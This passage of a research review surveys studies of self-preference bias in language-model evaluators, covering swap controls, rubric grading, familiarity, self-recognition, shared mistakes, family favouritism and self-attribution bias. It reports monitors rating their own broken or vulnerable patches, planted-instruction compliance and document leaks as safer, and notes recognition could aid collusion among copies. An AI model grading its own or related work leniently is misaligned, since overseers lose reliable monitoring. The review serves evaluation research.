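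The headline figure, 89.6%, is easy to misread because the paper's abstract and introduction describe it in nearly opposite ways. The abstract suggests that 89.6% of measured self-preference survives the control, but in the introduction Roytburg and colleagues write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it. The results support the introduction. For each judge and dataset, the main results table gives the percentage by which the control reduces the judge's vote for its own losing answers, and those 50 reductions average almost exactly 89.6%. The conclusion also gives the part that exceeds the control as 10.4%.

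The remaining 10% is an average, and judges varied around it. Some preferred other models' losing answers to their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average reduction. Others kept a substantial excess of self-preference. The differences are clearest in the Qwen2.5 results on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The third column below is the second minus the last.

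| Parameters | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for other models' losing answers | Excess for itself (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was close to the coin-tossing judge. It gave half its vote to the losing answer regardless of who wrote it, so its 41.7-point DBG score disappears once the control is applied. The 14-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of only 2.1 points but an excess of 9.2. The row for the 7-billion-parameter model averages over five opponents, while the other rows use only Llama-3.1-70B. Against that opponent alone, its excess was 3.3 points, which fits the trend even better.

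The two measures rank the models in nearly opposite orders, but both rankings are informative. The larger Qwen models are much better judges and vote for losing answers less often. But when they do make errors, a larger share favour their own answers, including more than half for the 32-billion-parameter model.

On the factual multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models' excess also rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. None of the four Llama models, including the two with 70 billion parameters, had a positive excess on the maths problems. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points there, but that figure comes from only 20 examples.

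### How good the control is

The swap control matches answers only by outcome, and two answers can lose to the same opponent even if one is much better. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries, the vote share they gave their own losing summaries was about 18 to 23 points lower than the share they gave other models' losing summaries. They may have been biased against themselves, but GPT-4's substitutes included DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both much newer, whose losing summaries may have been better. Worse substitutes could likewise create a positive excess.

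In checks by Roytburg and colleagues, judges' true win rates were close to those of their substitutes (correlation 0.85), so the substitutes were about as capable on average. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference.

A judge may favour its own output because it repeats the same mistake when grading, like the student who thinks that 7 × 8 = 54. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues took the tasks with known answers and kept only the substitutes that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, so part of it probably came from the judge agreeing with its own mistake. The 32-billion-parameter model's excess barely changed, at about 12 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. A shared final answer therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although the judge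 might still find its own reasoning toward that answer more convincing.

On open-ended tasks, models also decided which answer lost. For AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the reference panel of Chen, Wang and colleagues, which had disagreed with humans on about a quarter of individual comparisons. Some of the "losing" answers in the table above were therefore probably not worse. Mislabelling alone still can't easily explain why the excess rises with model size, because it also rises on the factual questions, which have an answer key.

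Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference if they reasoned at length before voting, but with the swap control, reasoning had inconsistent effects. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess on the maths problems from about −3 points to 18, and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's on the factual questions from 10 to −5.

The largest gap is that Roytburg and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model as a judge, and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4. Their judges were Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout models, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since the excess grew with size within the Qwen family, these results give little reassurance about the much more capable models that developers now use as evaluators. Other studies have tested newer models, but with different controls.

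### Grading against a rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether evaluators favour their own outputs even when they only have to say whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and began with criteria that a program can check. Some were instructions such as "no commas", and 5,685 were tests of whether code worked.

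One study measured self-preference by counting how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. It then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, because it raises both rates.

On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of these results were not statistically significant. On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on the coding tests correct, so a judge can be highly accurate and still strongly favour its own outputs.

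A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds, because a developer can't tell from the ratio alone how many bad programs would get through. To use invented rates, the ratio would be 20 if GPT-5 wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures, but also if it wrongly passed 2% and 0.1%.

Pombal and colleagues' design is close to the swap control, because it compares how a judge treats its own failures and other models' failures. But it pools failures from different problems instead of matching them one by one. GPT-5 presumably fails mostly on hard problems, where failures are also harder to spot, so the researchers grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was higher in the easier groups but fell to 1.1 in the hardest, which is indistinguishable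 from no self-preference. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's result, but it might still be explained by GPT-5 making the same mistake when writing code and when checking it.

On the simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two answers than when they scored a single answer or applied a rubric. This comparison left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost.

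Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations whose criteria include subjective ones such as tone. It has no answer key, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, the smallest Gemma 3 model almost 11, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.5. The two Llama 4 models wrongly passed their own failures less often than other models' failures. A bias of 4.6 points would be enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. The reference panel included a model from every family under test, which Pombal and colleagues think made the bias look smaller than it was.

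### The same answer before different judges

Two other studies from 2026 kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the newest models of any study here, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The main measure is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank that its own model gave it.

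All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for the two OpenAI models, at 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, Sol ranked its own answers between first and second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth (calculated from the published figures). In 200 simulated consultations, the average gap was smaller, about 0.5 to 0.6 places.

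Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. This is close to the maximum, because the other judges already ranked those answers about second on average, which left room to rise by only about one place. Opus ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors.

Weaker models, by contrast, can appear to favour themselves just because their rankings are partly random. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about seventh out of eight. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, so it would appear to favour itself by 2.5 places. Qwen's measured effect was only 0.32, which a little randomness could produce. Randomness can't explain the results for Opus 5 or Sol, since it would have pushed Opus's answers down and barely moved Sol's.

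The study had no equivalent of the swap control and no reference labels, and physician review was still incomplete, so Sol might have ranked its answers highly because they were better than the other judges' rankings indicated. This seems unlikely to explain why all eight judges favoured their own answers, but it could explain part of any one judge's result. Claude Sonnet 5's answers had nearly the same average rank as Sol's, so researchers could do a rough version of the swap by comparing Sol's rankings of its own answers with its rankings of Sonnet's.

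In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators that can read images. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored their own and each other's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers rescaled each judge's average scores to make strict and lenient judges comparable, then rescaled again for each caption writer to make good and bad writers comparable. The resulting measure is how many standard deviations a judge's rating of its own captions lies above the 12 judges' typical rating of them.

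This number was positive for all 12 models, whether or not the judges also saw human-written captions for reference. With references, it ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges (about 3.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed neither.

These scores are good evidence of the bias's direction but not of its size. They are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points a judge added, and a tiny difference can produce a large score when the other judges nearly agree. They can also depend heavily on a single judge. When Koyama and colleagues removed one model that had rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions unusually low, Qwen's own score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. They didn't run a swap control, so their results can't show how much of the preference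 depends on a caption being the judge's own. Judges might instead favour any text that looks familiar, as Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

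## Why evaluators favour their own outputs and similar ones

An evaluator could give its own answers extra credit because it finds them familiar, because it recognises them as its own, or because it makes the same mistakes when grading as when answering. All three can be true at once. If recognition is the only cause, a developer can remove the bias by using a different model as the grader, but if familiarity or shared mistakes matter, the evaluator will also favour the outputs of other models that resemble it.

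### Familiar text

When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Perplexity measures how badly these predictions matched the text. If the model gave the n words that actually appeared the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then

Perplexity = 1 / (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

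Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely words each time. If it had given each word a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. The same sentence could have a much higher perplexity under another model.

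A model generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. If judges overrate low-perplexity text, they will overrate their own answers, even without recognising them as their own, and answers from any model that writes similarly.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri looked for this effect in Chatbot Arena data, which records people's votes between two chatbots' answers. They first scored each judge's bias as how often it agreed with the human when the human preferred the judge's own answer, minus how often it agreed when the human preferred the other answer. GPT-4 scored 0.52, the highest of eight judges. It agreed with 94.5% of the 1,960 votes in its favour and 42.5% of the 278 votes against it.

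A perfect judge could get an even higher bias score, because human votes contain mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answers were really better in 95% of pairs, and people voted for the better answer 90% of the time. GPT-4 would get 86% of the votes, close to the 88% it actually got. A perfect judge would agree with over 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only about a third of the votes against it, because the rest would be mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.67.

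Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the win rates at a given difference in perplexity were similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so authorship seemed to have no effect beyond familiarity. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, didn't fit the pattern.

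The six judges were small models from 2023. The researchers couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, so they couldn't test the explanation on it. They suspected that GPT-4 was rewarding its own style. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

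### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own outputs because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that include human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model its own summary of an article beside one from another source and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred.

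GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while the other two models were close to chance at telling their summaries from all the alternatives. GPT-4 did much worse when it saw only one summary, giving a 4% probability that it had written its own summaries and a 20% probability that it had written Llama 2's.

To vary self-recognition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. They then asked these models the preference question, which was not part of the training. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer. The table gives GPT-3.5's average probability of choosing its own summary of a CNN/DailyMail article.

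| Training of GPT-3.5 | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognition, 500 articles from XSUM | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Which summary is longer | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Which summary has more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Self-preference rose with self-recognition, even when the training articles came from the other dataset. Panickssery and colleagues consider this initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They also see the control models' position on the same line as a sign that fine-tuning itself didn't distort the result.

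In the control rows, the length model had no training in recognition or preference, yet its scores on both questions moved together to below 0.2. It may have learned to answer any question about two summaries by choosing the longer one, which was usually not its own. If so, the model with recognition training may likewise have answered the preference question as if it were the recognition question. The experiment would then show that a judge favours its own outputs after it is trained to pick them out, but it would be weak evidence about judges without that training. The results for Llama 2 were also less consistent, with recognition scores ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 after recognition training on 500 articles.

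The researchers also labelled each summary with its source. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels, so the stated authorship affected its preference there. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered this preference from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preferences barely changed on either dataset.

Later work has cast doubt on how well models recognise their own text without special training. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most were right less than 90% of the time, the score a model would get by always saying no. When they had to name the author from a list of ten models, they did about as well as chance. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and others found no consistent self-recognition either, because the models picked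 whichever answer they judged best.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found the same habit in a study of up to 21 models. A model with this habit claims whatever text it rates highly, so its preference produces the apparent self-recognition, rather than the other way round. Panickssery and colleagues had ruled out the possibility that training improved the models' own summaries, but not this explanation. St. Amand and colleagues did find that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text in one format could improve recognition in others, and could make the model favour its own answers on AlpacaEval.

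A model may also react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models had lower entropy, meaning they were more certain of the next word, when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

### Shared mistakes

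A judge without an answer key tends to pass mistakes it would have made itself, whoever made them, just as a student who believes 7 × 8 = 54 will accept that answer from a classmate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests this using CAPA, a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement doesn't measure this well, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. CAPA corrects for chance in the same way as Scott's π, but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

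Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the correct option 60% on average on five-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 for the correct option plus 0.4 × 0.4 / 4 for the wrong ones, or 0.40. If observed agreement is 0.55, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

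The researchers tested 39 models on 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects. They used multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The models also answered the questions in their own words, and the judges marked these answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

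The 0.84 correlation overstates the role of similarity, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship that accuracy explains. These were between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four judges with at least 32 billion parameters, and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller judges. The smaller judges' marks also depended less on the graded model's accuracy.

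These results don't prove that shared mistakes cause the higher marks. Models with similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, and judges could be favouring the familiar style instead. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Using an evaluator from another developer may also help less as models improve. When each of 130 models was compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike.

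### Favouring relatives

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so both familiarity and shared mistakes predict that a judge will favour its relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated this preference separately from self-preference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained people also rated each one. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness, their statistical model is

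Judge's score = a + b × human score + s (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a relative wrote it)

Here a is the judge's general leniency and b is how closely it follows the human ratings. The self-preference s was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost zero for two weaker Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The family preference f was positive for the GPT and Claude families but not for Llama or Mistral.

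The effects were small, but a self-preference of about 0.02 is comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because most scores fell between 0.90 and 1. The human ratings were noisy, so some of the estimated favouritism may reflect real differences in quality. However, the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference without having any judge grade its own text. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four. The study then compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges, so that a strong family wouldn't look biased just because its answers were good.

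All four families got more support from their own judge than from the other judges, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Simply comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for the other families would have shown no bias, because Yi's answers were the weakest. Adding human verdicts for a subset of the comparisons didn't reduce the effect.

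Familiarity seems to account for much of this preference. Judges gave higher probabilities to text from related models, with a typical perplexity of about 2, against 4 for text from other families (calculated from the published averages). When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They warn that familiarity didn't necessarily cause 61% of the effect, because whatever makes a related model's text predictable could also make the judge rate it highly for other reasons.

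### What the causes require of an evaluator

None of these causes requires an evaluator to have a concept of itself or an aim. A language model predicts words in any text, so a judge can favour predictable answers without knowing who wrote them. A judge needs only a false belief to share a mistake with the answer it grades. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a judge could not have been favouring its own text, because it never saw any.

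Self-recognition comes closest to requiring that a model have a self, but a model can learn to tell its own summaries from others' by style, as it might learn to sort summaries by length. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model produced the text, and they point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. Recognition could help a capable model collude with copies of itself, so testing for it is useful in an inability argument. But an evaluator that fails every recognition test can still favour familiar text and accept mistakes that it would also make.

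### Choosing a weak relative as the evaluator

A developer that wants an evaluator too weak to scheme may choose an older or smaller model from the same family as the one it wants to grade. The two models may have learned the same habits and have the same blind spots. As an invented example, suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of the bugs in a general test. One is unrelated to a new coding model and also misses 20% of that model's bugs. The other is an older model from the same family that learned from much of the same code, and it misses 50% of the new model's bugs. The general test would rate the two evaluators equally and wouldn't reveal this difference.

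Goel and colleagues found that similarity had a stronger effect on the marks of smaller judges, which suggests that small size makes this bias worse. This seems to conflict with the swap control, in which the smallest Qwen judges gave their own losing answers no more credit than other models' losing answers.

Both can be true partly because "small" refers to different sizes in the two studies. The Qwen judges with no excess had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, while the smaller judges in Goel and colleagues' study had 7 to 27 billion. Roytburg and colleagues found an excess in judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same general instructions. Awuni and colleagues found that judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters favoured their relatives by 4.6 points, compared with 6.7 for larger judges. A rerun of those smaller judges without numerical compression, on fewer prompts, gave 6.6 points. None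 of these studies shows whether a judge with 1 billion parameters favours its relatives.

The two findings also concern different errors. A judge that votes at random has no excess preference for its own outputs, but it still passes many mistakes by related models. A judge may also favour its family's text without favouring its own. The two weaker Claude models showed almost no self-preference, yet Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that all the Claude judges showed family preference. They estimated that preference for the family as a whole, so this is weaker evidence about either model individually.

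Testing whether a weak evaluator favours its own answers therefore doesn't show whether it can grade a stronger related model. A more direct test would give the stronger model's wrong answers to the weak evaluator and to unrelated evaluators of similar skill, then compare how many each passes.

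## Verdicts that change with how a case is presented

Researchers usually need to know the right grade to show that an evaluator misgrades, but they can avoid this by giving it the same text twice and changing only the surroundings, such as where the text appears in the conversation, who supposedly wrote it, or what the grade will be used for. If the change has no bearing on the criterion and the verdict shifts by more than chance, at least one verdict is wrong. Familiar wording and shared mistakes can't cause such a shift by themselves, because the text stays the same.

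### The same action in a new conversation and in the old one

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some by the user and some by the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether it matters in whose turn an action appears. They used three formats:

- In the baseline format, the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
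- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the assistant's own earlier reply, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the last two formats than in the first. Those formats are practical for developers. After a coding agent writes a patch (a change to a program), asking it a follow-up question is simple, and it is cheaper than starting a new conversation because the model can reuse its earlier computation.

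The researchers say they tested ten models but name eleven, from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one coding task, models wrote patches for real software issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tests show whether a patch works. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something insecure. They kept only the patches that complied and so contained a vulnerability. For computer use, they prepared 200 scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails. They also used a simulated office in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email.

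The researchers also varied who had actually produced the action. In an on-policy test, the evaluator rates something it has just produced. In an off-policy test, it rates fixed material from another source, which the researchers can insert into the conversation as if the evaluator had written it. Developers often test monitors off-policy because they can reuse the same examples.

### How well the ratings separate good patches from bad ones

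Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every working patch outscores every broken one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose an evaluator rates three working patches 8, 7 and 5, and three broken ones 4, 3 and 2. The working patch has the higher rating in all nine pairings of a working patch with a broken one, so the AUROC is 1. If self-attribution bias raises the highest-rated broken patch from 4 to 6, that patch is rated above the working patch with a 5. The working patch then has the higher rating in only eight of the nine pairings, and the AUROC falls to 0.89. If every rating had instead risen by two points, the order would be the same and the AUROC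 would still be 1.

When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when they rated the patches in the turn after writing them, and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated them in the same turn. The evaluator ranked a broken patch above a working one in about one in 100 pairings in the new conversation, but in about one in nine in the same turn. The bias raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. Shared mistakes can't explain the fall, because the evaluator ranked nearly all the broken patches below working ones when it saw them in a new conversation.

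With patches from another source, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so a developer who tested either format off-policy would think that it worked. If the developer also chose a pass mark from those ratings, some of the agent's own broken patches would pass.

The paper describes this off-policy comparison inconsistently. In the text, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4, but the plot it refers to shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the plot is right, the on-policy and off-policy figures come from different judges. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't depend on this comparison, because the 0.99 baseline was also on-policy. A commenter on *Self-Attribution Bias*, the online summary of the study, also noticed that almost all the judges rated GPT-5's patches below GPT-5-nano's, which is surprising if the ratings track quality so well.

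### Unsafe actions

In one setting with planted instructions, self-attribution made an evaluator five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the instructions. All of these patches contained a vulnerability, so every extra approval was a false pass. How much damage this would do depends on how often the evaluator approved such patches without self-attribution.

In the office simulation of computer use, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract on the same bias, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

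These computer-use figures may overstate the bias. Khullar and colleagues excluded cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer action. The remaining ratings come from models that went along with the premise, and those models may be more lenient.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and the bias neither shrank nor grew steadily as the reasoning increased. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suspect the extra text made the situation less like the one in which the model had produced the action.

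The bias was usually strongest when the evaluator had actually written the material, and weak or absent when another model's work was presented the same way. The format alone therefore doesn't produce most of the bias, and the evaluator must also be reacting to something in its own text, perhaps its familiarity, though Khullar and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism. One exception was the set of 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, where ratings shifted even though all the scenarios were off-policy. Another was a set of fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, on which seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10.

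Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant part of the transcript into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes more computation, and it doesn't remove any preference the evaluator has for its own text. They also warn that their datasets and prompts were simple. They didn't study long tasks with many turns, and had little opportunity to study models that take extremely harmful actions without being pushed into them, so the size of the bias in real use is uncertain.

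### Stated authorship

Models may go easy on work that looks like their own, but telling them who wrote the insecure patches had little effect on their ratings in a test by Khullar and colleagues. In a new conversation, the researchers told each evaluator that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each evaluator's average ratings across the three versions were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale.

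Other tests have found similarly small effects. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 Python snippets with randomly assigned authors. It found no meaningful evidence that either agent favoured code attributed to its own company. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's ratings of a transcript moved by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when the prompt said Claude had written it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

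*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent effect of labels. To prevent judges from recognising a writing style, the researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated each other's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. When selections weren't labelled as the judge's own or another model's, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

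The researchers then paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had rated about equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were attributed to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other label.

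These results are closer to Khullar and colleagues' than they look. An effect of 0.43 points is about 7% of the scale's range, while stating who wrote the insecure patches typically changed scores by up to 5%. The material may explain the remaining difference, since whether a patch has a security hole is less a matter of taste than whether story ingredients are original. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label didn't make judges more generous on every measure.

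Labels have a larger effect when they contrast a human with an AI. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own version of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

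| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage is "human-written" | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The difference between the last two rows is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. The result was similar when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment with texts from 14 models, the effect was 25.8 points, and the models were biased against AI writing in general, including their own. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed a human prejudice in training. That would fit the human results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

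Changing a document's filename can slightly shift the scores that the newest evaluators give it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own documents under names such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". He collected 152 scores for each combination of judge, document and name. On average, the names moved scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, and the judges showed no consistent preference for their own names.

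But the effects on individual documents were larger than the averages. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when it was labelled with Claude's name than with rival models' names, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. The average effect over all four documents was only −0.10, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the label hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by models, all three judges scored texts labelled with a person's name 0.11 to 0.13 points higher on average than texts labelled with a model's name.

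The effect of Claude's name also depended on how the document reached the evaluator. When Popov pasted the exam answer into the prompt through one service, adding the name raised Sonnet's average from 3.56 to 4.25. When he pasted it through a different tool, the average was almost unchanged (5.57 and 5.58). When Sonnet opened the answer as a file, the name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This check covered one model and one document, too few for a general estimate, but it suggests that developers should test an evaluator in the setup where they will use it. Popov recommends scrambling filenames and other metadata before grading, and averaging the scores of several models.

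### A sentence about what the scores will cause

In the experiments above, the extra information was about the author. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, instead told evaluators what would happen to the model they were grading. Before grading began, they fixed a set of 1,520 responses that included safe and helpful answers, subtly harmful ones, openly harmful ones and refusals. Three evaluators (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), producing 18,240 verdicts.

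The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the other prompts said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from use, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

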